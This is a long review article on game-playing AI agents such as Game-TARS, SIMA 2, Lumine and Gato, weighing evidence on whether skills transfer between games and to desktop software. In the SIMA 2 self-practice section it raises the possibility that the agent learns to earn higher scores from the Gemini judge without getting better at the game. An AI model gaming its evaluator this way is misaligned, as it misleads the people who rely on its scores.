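Game-TARS controls a computer with three operations: `mouseMove(dx, dy)`, `mouseClick(button)` and `keyPress(keys)`. It can also do nothing or write a thought. It acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds. It uses the same operations in a 2D puzzle, a 3D world or a desktop program.

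The ByteDance team trained it from vision-language models in two stages. The main stage used more than 500 billion tokens, the small units of text and images that a model processes. These included about 20,000 hours of play from roughly 100 games. A shorter second stage used about 2,000 hours from roughly 500 games. The team also trained the model on image captions, questions about pictures, and recordings of agents writing code, doing research and using ordinary software.

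VPT learned from 70,000 hours of play, and Game-TARS learned from less than a third as many. If Game-TARS transfers better, the variety of games may be the reason, but the number of hours is not.

Recorded play is very repetitive. A player who walks across a field holds W for several seconds, and more than 90% of the actions in the team's recordings were the same as the action before. A network trained on such data can do well by copying its last action. The team therefore gave repeated actions less weight in training:

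$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \omega_t \log P(a_t \mid H_t), \qquad \omega_t = \gamma^{\,k_t-1}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $H_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row the player has taken the same action. The first step of a new action has a weight of 1, and each repeat has half the weight of the step before. If a player holds the attack button for 60 steps to collect a log, those steps together have slightly less weight than two single-step actions.

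To test the effect of the reduced weights, the team also trained a version without them. The version with reduced weights predicted 47% of the players' actions correctly, compared with 59% for the other version. But on steps where the action changed, it predicted 39% correctly, compared with 12%. It also played better, especially in combat, where its success rate was 22.2%, compared with 14.5%.

Sharing a keyboard between games is difficult because the same key can have different functions. In the second stage of training, the team therefore included recordings with randomly reassigned keys. For example, it might replace every W with X and tell the model that X means "move forward". It also scaled mouse movements by random amounts, since the same movement can turn the camera a little in one game and a lot in another. These exercises taught the model to work out its controls from instructions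 and recent experience, which a common set of actions evidently did not do by itself.

Game-TARS also has a longer memory than VPT. It keeps recent images in full but only its written thoughts from older steps, so it can retain information from more than 2,000 steps, or roughly two to three minutes of play. It learned to write these thoughts partly from people who spoke aloud while playing, and the team trained it to think only at important moments.

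### What more data did

The researchers compared device-level actions with screen-coordinate actions, such as clicking on an object at a given position, as they increased the training data. Screen-coordinate actions performed better when there was little data. The team attributes this to device-level actions being an unfamiliar output for the underlying vision-language models. With much more game data, device-level actions performed almost as well.

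The team then added 200 billion tokens from other games, and the device-level agent's success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. The rate reached 72% with captions, questions about images and videos, and recordings of other kinds of agent.

The rise to 65% is good evidence that training on other games can help in Minecraft. It is weaker evidence for device-level actions, because the team did not report training a screen-coordinate agent on the same 200 billion tokens. That experiment would test the team's claim, which may be true, that screen-coordinate actions require a lot of preprocessing and do not carry over naturally between games. The extra data also increased both the amount and the variety of play, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

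A shared keyboard and mouse interface can't fully explain the last seven points of gain, because captions contain no actions, and coding and research agents mostly use text commands and tools. The gain probably comes from better understanding of images, language and plans.

*NitroGen* (2026), a paper on an agent trained from gamepad recordings, keeps the interface the same and compares networks of the same design with and without earlier training on other games. After both had trained on the same recordings of a new game, the pre-trained network did on average 10% better than the one trained from scratch in one game and 25% better in another. So broader training has some benefit of its own, though it was modest here.

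### Browser games, Doom and MiniWorld

Four of the unseen games came from Poki, a website of free browser games. They were a racing game, a jumping game, a flying game and Temple Run, in which the player dodges obstacles while running. The team measured the time to the first checkpoint in the racing game and counted the levels completed in 20 seconds in the jumping game. It compared the smallest version of Game-TARS with GPT-5 and with at least four people who had never played the games.

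Game-TARS beat the people at jumping and flying, and its results were close to theirs or better in most of the games. It played zero-shot, with the rules and controls but no practice. However, the games paused while the model computed its next action. Much of the difficulty of racing and running games for people is reacting quickly, so the comparison favours the model. The researchers also reported each model's best result from at least five runs, which is weak evidence of how reliably it plays.

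The next test used ViZDoom, a research version of the 1993 shooter Doom. Game-TARS earned more reward than GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps. Doom was not among its training games, so it learned to peek around corners and dodge projectiles by playing other games. The team also reports good results on nearly all maps in MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator in which agents look for objects and avoid obstacles.

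These results are strong evidence of transfer to unseen games, but not to wholly unfamiliar kinds of game. The training set included racing and shooting games, so steering and aiming were not new skills.

The Game-TARS results do not show how much the interface contributed to transfer. In the browser games, GPT-5 received the same instructions and list of actions as Game-TARS, so the two models differed in training, not in controls. No version of Game-TARS was tested on these games with a different interface.

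The team did test whether thinking in words helps. With occasional written thoughts, the model's score in the number puzzle 2048 rose from 445 to 924, and its time to reach the checkpoint in the racing game fell from 12.4 seconds to 9.3. Its score in Doom fell from 13.2 to 11.5. The controls were the same with and without written thoughts, so language made a large difference in 2048, which requires planning.

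### Changing the action type in Minecraft

*OpenHA*, by Wang and colleagues, compared several types of action more directly. Every agent started from the same vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and a program converted VPT's recordings into different kinds of command. The table gives success rates in percent on the same three groups of Minecraft tasks as before.

| Type of action | Example | Embodied | Menus | Combat |
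|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and screen position | Approach the sheep at (200, 300) | 37.1 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| Movement | "Go forward, turn left" | 27.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Named skill | "Chop down trees" | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Learned code | A symbol for a short series of inputs | 24.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Device-level action | Hold W and move the mouse by (4, −1) | 27.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |

The choice of action interface clearly matters, but no type is best at everything. An agent that can only issue commands like "turn left" cannot pick an item from a menu, so it fails every menu task. Device-level actions do much better on menu tasks, while screen positions work better for finding things and fighting. Results vary even more between individual tasks. The movement agent succeeded almost every time at killing a sheep, and the named-skill agent chopped down trees in 95% of attempts.

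The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The device-level agent trained on more than twice as many tokens as the others, and the others relied on smaller networks, which may have carried out good commands badly. All the tests also took place in Minecraft, so they measure how well each type works on new tasks there, not how well it transfers to another game.

Wang and colleagues also trained one agent on several types of action. For part of the training, each movement or screen-position command was paired with the device-level action that carried it out. When this agent played with device-level actions alone, it succeeded more often than an agent trained only on those actions. Its success rate was 32.5% rather than 25.8% in menus and 31.9% rather than 10.0% in combat, with little difference on embodied tasks. The gains for the other action types are hard to judge, because some identical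 scores are listed under the mixed agent in one table and under an agent trained on a single type in another. Combining recordings that use different kinds of command can therefore help, at least when a common set of low-level actions links them.

He and colleagues built an agent that switches between types of action. Its final training rewarded success and penalized long outputs, which favored using a short high-level command whenever one would work. They report that it significantly outperformed agents restricted to one type.

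### The same model with two interfaces

Ouyang and colleagues tested five models on browser games using two interfaces, general computer commands and commands written for each game, and the results were nearly identical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got on average 38.3% of the way to its goals with the general commands and 39.3% with the game-specific ones. ByteDance's Seed-1.8 scored 39.8% and 39.0%. The largest gap between interfaces for any model was 1.8 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the whole benchmark ten times for two of the models, the average gaps were 0.2 and 0.3 points, less than the normal variation between runs. A person new to the games scored 64.1%.

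Each game-specific command stood for a single fixed input, so the experiment mainly tested whether the names of the inputs matter, and apparently they matter very little for models that can read. AlphaStar has to learn what each of its outputs does, but a language model can understand a command like `weapon_fire()` from its name and use it straight away. So a task-specific interface is much less of an obstacle to an agent that understands language.

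Interfaces make a bigger difference when they also change the information available to the agent. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on eight stages of Minecraft's survival game, from collecting wood to fighting the Ender Dragon, the final boss. It varied the observations and the actions separately, and paused the game while the model generated each response. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the following percentages of checkpoints.

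| What the model received | Keyboard and mouse | Tool commands |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Text description | 38.6 | 81.0 |

The tool commands perform actions such as mining a block or crafting an item. They raised the model's score from 38.6 to 81.0 when it had an accurate text description of its surroundings, but lowered the score slightly when the model had to find its targets in a screenshot. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also gained a lot from tool commands with text and little or nothing with screenshots, while GLM-5.3-flash gained almost nothing with text. Each model attempted each stage only once, so small differences mean little, but a gain that more than doubles the score is too large to dismiss.

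Xie and colleagues also gave the models macros for finding paths, crafting items with all their ingredients and fighting the dragon. With the game running in real time, these raised Claude's score on the survival stages from 51.2 to 98.9. On 20 maps made by players, which include mazes, puzzles and jumping courses, its score rose only from 28.4 to 39.6, and the other three models gained less than four points. The macros were written for survival play and mostly helped there, but they did not make the models worse at the other maps, perhaps because the models still had the basic commands.

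Small changes to the controls can determine whether agents that learn by trial and error learn at all. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) tested different sets of available actions while keeping the learning algorithm the same within each game. In Doom, agents that turned with a freely moving mouse learned only the easiest of three tasks. In a small StarCraft II task about producing marines, agents needed the game to block commands that were currently unavailable, and removing unnecessary commands improved their final scores.

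Kanervisto and colleagues found that fewer actions were not always better. Extra buttons helped in the harder Doom tasks, and the number of actions made no clear difference across six Atari games. The experiments measured how well agents learned each game, not whether they could then play another. The results explain why designers simplify controls, but an interface that speeds up learning in one game could still make transfer harder.

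### Gato's many action formats

DeepMind's Gato is the main evidence against the idea that an agent needs one common interface. *A Generalist Agent* describes how the team turned text, button presses and robot movements into tokens for a single network. Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The team divided the range of continuous values, such as the force at a robot's joint, into 1,024 intervals and numbered each one. The network predicted the next number in the sequence, as a language model predicts the next word, and software converted the result back into an action.

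Gato trained on 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it reached at least half the expert score. So a single network can learn many incompatible sets of actions. The team tested whether this also helps it with a new task by leaving four tasks out of the training data.

The researchers wanted Gato to copy a new task from a demonstration, without further training, but it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration. So they fine-tuned a smaller version, with 364 million parameters, on a limited number of examples of each task. To see which earlier training helped, they compared networks trained on everything, on tasks from the same family, on text and images only, or on nothing.

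| Held-out task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data helped most, then the same family; text and images gave no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | The same order, with a smaller gap; text and images made it worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | The same family was nearly enough; text and images also helped |
| Boxing on Atari | No benefit; the untrained network seemed to do best |

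In the cart and assembly tasks, adding data from other task families gave better results than using data from the same family alone, even though the other families used different action formats. Text and image data alone did not help, so the improvement probably came from the other control tasks. This is evidence that experience can transfer between interfaces, at least with some further training.

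Although Gato's training transferred to the cart task despite the different interfaces, it did not help with boxing. The training data included dozens of other Atari games, which all use the same joystick and button as boxing. The researchers suspect that boxing looked too different from the rest of the data.

*Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) reasonably suggests that Gato's approach works only if the token sequences from different tasks contain patterns that generalise. Balancing different bodies may involve similar corrections even when the controls differ, but the winning moves in boxing and Pong may have little in common.

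Model size also affected transfer. The team fine-tuned Gato models of several sizes, all with the same action format, to stack blocks with a simulated robot arm. Larger models generally needed fewer demonstrations, and the smallest, with 79 million parameters, did clearly worse than the others.

The ByteDance researchers object that Gato still needed a separate encoding for each domain's actions, so it fell short of a universal interface. This is a fair point about engineering work and zero-shot use, since Gato could not operate a new program until somebody had decided how to encode the program's controls. But it doesn't explain why Gato's Atari training didn't help it in boxing, where the encoding was already in place.

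## Do agents trained on many games transfer to unseen ones?

Agents trained on many games can play some games they didn't train on, but most of those closely resemble their training games. The best results come from agents that use a keyboard and mouse and start from a vision-language model. In 2025 one such agent, Lumine, trained in a single game and then finished a five-hour chapter of another. Its successor, Lumine 2, trained on 134 games and completed an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 it had never seen. An older agent, SIMA, also used a keyboard and mouse and trained in many games, but it could do very little in unfamiliar ones.

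### SIMA's first attempts

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is a Google DeepMind project. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes how the first version learned by behavioural cloning from people playing in more than ten 3D environments. These were a mix of commercial games, such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, and simulators made for research.

SIMA received the screen image and a written instruction, such as "go to your ship", and responded with key presses and mouse movements. The team focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to complete. For some of the gameplay recordings, one person told another what to do while both watched the same view.

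It can be hard to tell whether such an agent is following its instructions. An agent that sees a carrot, a knife and a cutting board may cut the carrot whatever it is told to do. DeepMind therefore tried to test several instructions from the same starting point. To strengthen the instruction's effect on the agent's actions, it used the same method as STEVE-1, which exaggerates the difference between the action scores with and without the instruction.

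The first SIMA transferred poorly to two unseen games, ASKA and Minecraft. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) compared it with its successor in both. ASKA is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. In Minecraft, the team used 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark and started each in 15 different worlds. The team also recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics.

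| Unseen game | SIMA | SIMA 2 | People new to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA | Only the simplest tasks, such as opening the map | Various harder tasks | About 32% success on 25 tasks |
| Minecraft | 2 of 50 kinds of task | 26 of 50 kinds of task | About 19% success on 16 tasks |

The 26 kinds of task do not amount to a success rate of 52%. The figure appears to count every kind of task that SIMA 2 completed at least once. An agent that succeeded in only 5% of its attempts at every task, with one attempt in each of the 15 worlds, would on average complete

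$$50 \times \left(1 - 0.95^{15}\right) \approx 27$$

of the 50 at least once. SIMA 2's real success rate was higher than 5%, because it beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in both games.

The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching those of a person new to the game, but it warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. The researchers also counted only people's first attempts, because after two or three tasks players had learned the mechanics and layout and were no longer beginners.

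### What changed in SIMA 2

The controls can't explain the difference between the two agents, because both used a keyboard and mouse. The training games can't explain it either, because they were largely the same. Of the ten environments SIMA 2 trained in, only the building game Space Engineers was new.

SIMA 2 differed from the first SIMA mainly in that it started from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller vision-language models. The first SIMA had used pretrained networks for images but learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its training instructions. The first SIMA had seen campfires in training but struggled to find one in ASKA, where they look different. SIMA 2 wrote that an object in the distance might be a campfire, walked over and confirmed that it was.

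For SIMA 2, the team also added training examples in which Gemini had written out the reasoning behind a player's actions, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. Since the team changed the model and the training together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to complete most game tasks without training in games. The team tested ordinary Gemini models on tasks from SIMA 2's training environments, after putting considerable effort into the prompts. Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. These models could read instructions and had keyboard and mouse controls, but they had not learned to use the controls in a 3D world. SIMA 2, which had learned from recorded play in the same environments, came close to the success rate of experienced players.

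General-purpose models look stronger in simpler games. In the GameWorld browser games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than half as much progress towards the goals as a person new to the games. But GameWorld measures progress rather than completed tasks, so its scores can't be compared directly with Gemini's.

Training in games also made SIMA 2 lose some of the knowledge it started with. Its scores were lower than the original Gemini model's by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on advanced science questions. The SIMA Team calls the regression minor. The drop of almost a fifth on the science questions seems more than minor, but the model kept most of its ability.

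The team also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-driven game about cleaning up a planet with a suction tool. None of the training games had such a tool. The agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It worked out from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it should hold down the left mouse button.

### Practice without human recordings

SIMA 2 improved a great deal in ASKA when it could practise there. The SIMA Team set up a loop in which one Gemini model proposed a task based on the current state of the game and SIMA 2 attempted it. Another Gemini model scored the attempt from video on a scale of 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts, and the loop repeated.

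The team first measured the improvement on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. The original SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because the model that scored the final performance also supplied the training signal. An agent can learn to earn higher scores from that model without getting much better at the game. But the team also ran the full loop, with Gemini choosing the tasks, and then tested how far the agent could get in the game. After this practice, and with a person instructing it, the agent built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further than the original SIMA 2. It had also learned to use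 ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite different from the menus in its training games and had given it trouble at first.

This is adaptation with further training, not zero-shot transfer. It is still useful evidence about the keyboard and mouse interface, because the agent could learn a new game without new commands or any recordings of people playing it.

The team repeated the process in worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive 3D scenes from a description or an image. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The tasks mainly involved finding and walking to things, so they don't test whether the agent can learn a game's rules.

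Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* announcement (2025) reports that the agent can apply what it knows about "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another. It also reports that the agent still struggles with precise mouse and keyboard control and with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning, and that it remembers only its recent interactions.

### Lumine trained in one game

*Lumine* (2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed research group, provides evidence that an agent can transfer to another game after learning to act in only one. The group started from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it in Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game.

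The team trained it in three stages. It first imitated 1,731 hours of human play, learning to interact with objects, then to fight and use menus, and later to navigate. It then learned to follow instructions from another 200 hours of recordings paired with them. The last stage used only 15 hours of play with written reasoning, so that the model would reason when a decision required it.

While the game runs in real time, Lumine receives five images per second and produces 30 keyboard and mouse actions per second, or six for each image. Its context holds up to 20 recent steps, about four seconds of play, along with its earlier written reasoning.

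The tests moved gradually further from the training data. Lumine completed all of them.

| Test | What was new | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| First act of Genshin Impact's opening story | Little, since the training data covered it | 1 hour |
| Second and third acts | Missing from the reasoning examples, but not from the recorded play | 4 hours |
| First mission in Liyue, another region | The region and its missions | 1 hour |
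| Missions in Wuthering Waves | The game | 100 minutes |
| First chapter of Honkai: Star Rail | The game | 5 hours |

The last two tests were zero-shot. In Wuthering Waves, Lumine took 107 minutes, while people new to the game took 101.

These results weaken the explanation that agents transfer poorly because they trained in only one game. Like Lumine, VPT trained in one game with a keyboard and mouse, and it learned from about 36 times as many hours of play. Lumine had a much larger network that could already read and recognise objects. But Baker and colleagues never tested VPT in another game, so its transfer can't be compared with Lumine's. Wuthering Waves also plays much like Genshin Impact, whereas the VPT experiments included no game as similar to Minecraft.

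*Lumine* points out that commercial games rarely give outside software access to their internal state, and that the research environments that do each have their own conventions. A keyboard-and-mouse interface let the team record people playing Genshin Impact and then run the same agent in two other games.

### Lumine 2 and 134 games

*Lumine 2* (Zou and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to far more games, training an agent on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. Like Lumine, the agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse in real time. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, it starts from Qwen3.5-9B, a later model in the same family as Lumine's base model.

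The agent finished the main story of the role-playing game Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours, and Genshin Impact's opening story in 14.3 hours. Zou and colleagues describe it as the first agent to complete the main stories of modern big-budget games.

Lumine 2 also completed the story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was not in its training data. This result is more relevant to transfer because the missions and characters were new to the agent. But the expansion keeps the original game's controls, menus and combat, so the test is closer to Lumine's test in a new region of Genshin Impact than to a test in a different game.

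Lumine 2 also played games absent from its training, including Honkai: Star Rail and the martial-arts action game Phantom Blade Zero. Faisal reports that the researchers tested 35 games, 14 of them unseen, and that the agent made hours of progress in each. This is the broadest test of transfer among these agents, but it is hard to compare with the others because Faisal found no success rates for individual games and no record of how often the agent had to retry.

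Story games usually return a defeated player to a recent checkpoint, so an agent that loses a fight nine times and wins on the tenth attempt still finishes the story. Lumine 2's total time in Cyberpunk 2077 limits how much of it could have gone to retries, since the average player takes about 27.3 hours, according to a website that collects completion times. But people also stop to explore and listen to conversations, so a faster time doesn't mean that Lumine 2 plays better.

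Zou and colleagues write that "low-level control is no longer the primary bottleneck". They attribute Lumine 2's recurring failures to problems with memory and in-context learning, which is learning from recent experience without changing the network's weights. The agent keeps 24 seconds of recent play in detail and a less detailed record of the last several minutes, but a player in a 20-hour game may need to remember a conversation from the day before or a rule explained once at the start.

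In-context learning is especially important in an unseen game. The people who tried ASKA and Minecraft for the SIMA 2 tests stopped being beginners after two or three tasks. An agent with fixed weights can improve that quickly only if it stores and uses what it has just learned.

If Zou and colleagues are right, controlling the keyboard and mouse is no longer the main difficulty in games of this kind. That would be a big change since VPT, for which even simple crafting was difficult. SIMA 2's developers still listed precise control as an unsolved problem in late 2025, but they used a different model and different games, so the two assessments don't necessarily conflict.

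### Gamepads and more recordings

A gamepad is another interface that many games share. *NitroGen* uses 40,000 hours of internet video from more than 1,000 games, in which players displayed their inputs live on screen. A network trained to read this display labels each frame with the player's actions, whereas VPT's inverse dynamics model would have needed to learn how each new game responds to inputs.

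Training on so many games brought only a modest measured benefit in a new one. The result is also weak evidence about zero-shot play, because the network first trained on recordings of the new game.

The labelling method probably also skews the data towards fast action games and away from slow strategy games, because players are more likely to display their inputs when viewers care about precise timing.

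Game companies have begun to develop such agents too. In October 2026, a team that included miHoYo researchers released GameScaling, a family of models that play with a keyboard and mouse (TechNode, 2026, *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games*). A month later, *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games* (Sada, 2026) described what appears to be the same project, a collaboration with the National University of Singapore and Tsinghua University. *miHoYo、ゲームを遊ぶAIの研究成果を公開。AIがゲーム画面を見てキーボード＆マウスを操作* (Matsumoto, 2026) reports that the researchers tested their agent on two side quests and seven minigames in miHoYo's own Honkai: Star Rail. These tests are evidence of transfer only if the training data excluded that game, and a developer can easily record as much play of its own game as it wants.

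### How new are the unseen games?

An "unseen" game is one that was missing from the training recordings, but in most of these tests much of the game was still familiar to the agent.

| Unseen game or expansion | Agent | What the agent already had |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA | SIMA 2 | Training in Valheim, another survival game with a Norse setting |
| Minecraft | SIMA 2 | Training in gathering, crafting and building games, and Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft |
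| The Gunk | SIMA 2 | Practice in moving and using tools, but not with this tool |
| Wuthering Waves | Lumine | Training in Genshin Impact, which has similar mechanics |
| Honkai: Star Rail | Lumine | Training in a role-playing game by the same company |
| Phantom Liberty | Lumine 2 | Experience of the game it expands |

The SIMA Team acknowledges that ASKA and Minecraft are similar in some ways to the training games, because players explore open land, gather resources, fight, build and craft in all of them. It therefore added tests in The Gunk and the Genie 3 worlds, which differed more from the training data. But the team only demonstrated the agent in The Gunk, without reporting a success rate, and there was little to do in the Genie 3 worlds.

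Honkai: Star Rail has the same developer as Genshin Impact, but it is a harder test of transfer than that suggests. Its combat is turn-based, while Genshin Impact's happens in real time, so Lumine could not simply reuse what it had learned about fighting. The two games do present missions, conversations and menus in a similar way, and much of a story chapter consists of working through these.

Using the same keyboard and mouse interface across games helps agents transfer partly because many games assign the same actions to the same keys. In most 3D PC games, W, A, S and D move the character, the mouse turns the camera and the space bar makes the character jump. An agent that learned these controls in Genshin Impact already knows most of the controls in Wuthering Waves.

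Researchers could test how much control conventions matter by reassigning the keys in an unseen game and explaining the new controls in writing. The Game-TARS team did something similar during training, when it swapped keys in some recordings. A large drop in performance would suggest that the agent was relying on key assignments from its training games, while steady performance would show that it can learn controls from instructions.

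Text from the internet can also make a game familiar to an agent. Minecraft has many online guides, so Gemini had probably learned how to make a pickaxe before SIMA 2 played any game. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use this knowledge. It chose ASKA because the game had been available only since June 2024, so Gemini would have been trained on less text about it. SIMA 2 did much better than the first SIMA in both games, so its improvement doesn't depend entirely on the game being well known. Wuthering Waves is a useful test for the same reason as ASKA, because it came out after Qwen2-VL's knowledge cutoff.

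An agent can know what a game guide says and still be unable to follow it. It may have learned from text to look for iron underground, for example, but it still has to walk to a cave without falling into lava. The ordinary Gemini models had the same kind of background knowledge and completed only a few percent of SIMA 2's training tasks.

Pausing made the Game-TARS browser tests easier, but Lumine and Lumine 2 played in real time. Some of SIMA's games kept running while the agent was computing, so DeepMind trained it to predict actions slightly ahead of the current image. That way, a key press would still fit the situation when it reached the game.

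StarCraft II would be much less familiar to any of these agents. In SIMA 2's commercial training games, the player controls one character in a 3D world, as in most of the ten games named in the abstract of *Lumine 2*. None of the ten is a real-time strategy game. A StarCraft II player looks down on the map, drags boxes around groups of units and manages several places at once, including some off screen. The player also has no checkpoint to return to after losing an army. The habits that carry over from Genshin Impact to Wuthering Waves would be of little use in StarCraft II.

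## Does skill learned in games carry over to desktop software?

Skill learned in games may carry over to desktop software, but there is little direct evidence. The papers that introduced AlphaStar, DreamerV3 and VPT report no tests on desktop software. AlphaStar and DreamerV3 could not have been tested on it, because neither has a command for clicking a button or typing a word. VPT could have moved a pointer around a desktop, but it can press only six letter keys and sees the screen as a 128 by 128 pixel image, so it would have failed at most tasks whatever it had learned in Minecraft.

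Some later agents play games and operate ordinary software using the same keyboard and mouse actions. But they either trained on both or get their ability from a general-purpose model, so we can't tell from their scores what the games contributed.

### Early attempts at a shared interface

The idea of using one interface for both games and software predates all three agents. In December 2016, OpenAI released a platform with about a thousand environments, including Atari and Flash games, Grand Theft Auto V and simple browser tasks. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that each program ran behind a remote desktop. The agent received screen pixels and sent back key presses and mouse movements, so it didn't need access to the program's source code or a game API.

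OpenAI's aim for the project was a single agent that could use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and it promised a transfer benchmark within weeks. None of the results at launch measured transfer. Playing Pong at four times the normal speed, an agent scored +17 out of 21 after an hour of training, while people scored −11. Other agents learned racing games. Some browser tasks were too hard to explore by trial and error, but agents could learn them by imitating people.

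The general interface also created problems that a game API would have avoided. Agents had to play in real time, and over the public internet they took about 150 milliseconds to react. Each Flash game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a separate network to read scores off the screen. Even so, only 100 of the first 1,000 Flash games came with a reward.

The browser tasks became a separate research project, *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), a platform on which agents complete tasks on the internet with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Its small practice tasks ranged from clicking a button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. Other researchers later extended these tasks into a benchmark called MiniWoB++, and many of them simplified the controls by letting agents act directly on the elements in a page's underlying structure. An agent could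 then press a button without moving a pointer to it. DreamerV3's designers made a similar choice when they replaced Minecraft's menus with crafting commands.

*A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) returned to keyboard and mouse actions and argued that earlier agents had mainly lacked data. Shi and colleagues had collected 17 hours of demonstrations, and agents that only imitated these demonstrations solved 5% more tasks than a random policy. Humphreys's team at DeepMind collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, or about 6,300 hours. They trained one agent on all 104 MiniWoB++ tasks with a mixture of behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning, and its average score matched that of people. When the agent was trained on a thousandth of the demonstrations, imitation added almost nothing to what it learned through reinforcement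 learning.

The study shows transfer, though only among simple web tasks. With the same amount of practice on each task, an agent trained on all 104 did much better than separate agents trained on one task each.

Humphreys and colleagues also tested an agent that acted directly on page elements. It scored lower than the agent with a keyboard and mouse, partly because it couldn't drag, highlight text or click a particular point in a drawing. The keyboard-and-mouse agent also had an advantage in the comparison, because the demonstrations came from people using those devices and didn't fit the other agent's commands. In addition to the screen image, it received a list of the page's elements as text, and its performance fell by 75% without that list.

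### How desktop control differs from game control

Aiming in a shooter and clicking a button both involve a mouse, but they are quite different skills. On a desktop, an agent can usually name a point on the screen and click there, and the right point depends only on the current picture. In a 3D game, where the mouse turns the camera, the agent has to choose how far to move it, and the effect depends on a sensitivity setting $s$ that the agent can't see:

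$$\text{turn} \approx s \times dx.$$

Choi and colleagues tested their inverse dynamics model on Battlefield 6, a game it had never trained on, and the sizes of the mouse movements it inferred were off by a factor of more than three. When they showed the model a short stretch of play from the game beforehand, the sizes were nearly right without further training. This ability to adjust is valuable in a new shooter but almost useless in desktop software such as a spreadsheet.

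Games and desktop software also differ in timing. Most desktop software doesn't change while the user thinks, so an agent can be slow. UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent from ByteDance, took an average of four seconds per step, according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Game-TARS would take 40 to 80 actions in that time. Humphreys and colleagues' agent looked at the screen about twice a second, which was enough for most web tasks. But in one task, where the user has to repeat a sequence of flashing buttons, the agent often missed a button and never scored.

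Reasoning before acting also helps more in some programs than in others. Occasional written thoughts helped Game-TARS in 2048 but not in Doom. When the ByteDance researchers made it write a thought before every action, its 2048 score rose slightly further, to 986, but its Doom score fell to 7.2, little more than half its score without thoughts. They blame the drop partly on the agent wrongly concluding that it had already reached its goal. Desktop work is usually more like 2048, since pausing to read a dialog box rarely does any harm.

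Games and office programs overlap most in their menus, but office tasks also require exact text. A player who aims slightly too far left can correct the mistake a moment later, while a mistyped file name stays wrong until somebody notices. Most action games give an agent little practice at typing or at reading more than a few words at a time.

### Cradle's games and office programs

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested one agent, *Cradle*, on both games and desktop software. Cradle is a set of prompts and tools built around OpenAI's GPT-4o. It watches a short video of the screen, checks whether its last action worked, decides what to do next, and writes Python functions that press keys and move the mouse. It can save and reuse these functions, so it builds its own macro actions from keyboard and mouse controls. The researchers also wrote some functions in advance.

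The table gives some of its results.

| Program | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Follow a companion on horseback or foot | 5 of 5 attempts |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Protect the companion in a fight at night | 1 of 5 attempts |
| Stardew Valley | Grow and harvest a parsnip | 4 of 5 attempts |
| Stardew Valley | Buy seeds in town and return home | 1 of 5 attempts |
| Dealer's Life 2 | Run a pawn shop for a week | Average profit of 39.6% |
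| Cities: Skylines | Build a city | Average peak population of 450 |
| OSWorld | 369 desktop tasks | 7.8% completed |

In Red Dead Redemption 2, Cradle worked through the first two story missions, which take a new player about 40 minutes. It could retry from a checkpoint when it failed. The researchers paused this game and Stardew Valley while GPT-4o was responding, but left the other programs running. In Cities: Skylines, Cradle usually left some water pipes unconnected. When a person corrected its mistakes with up to three small changes, the average population rose to 850.

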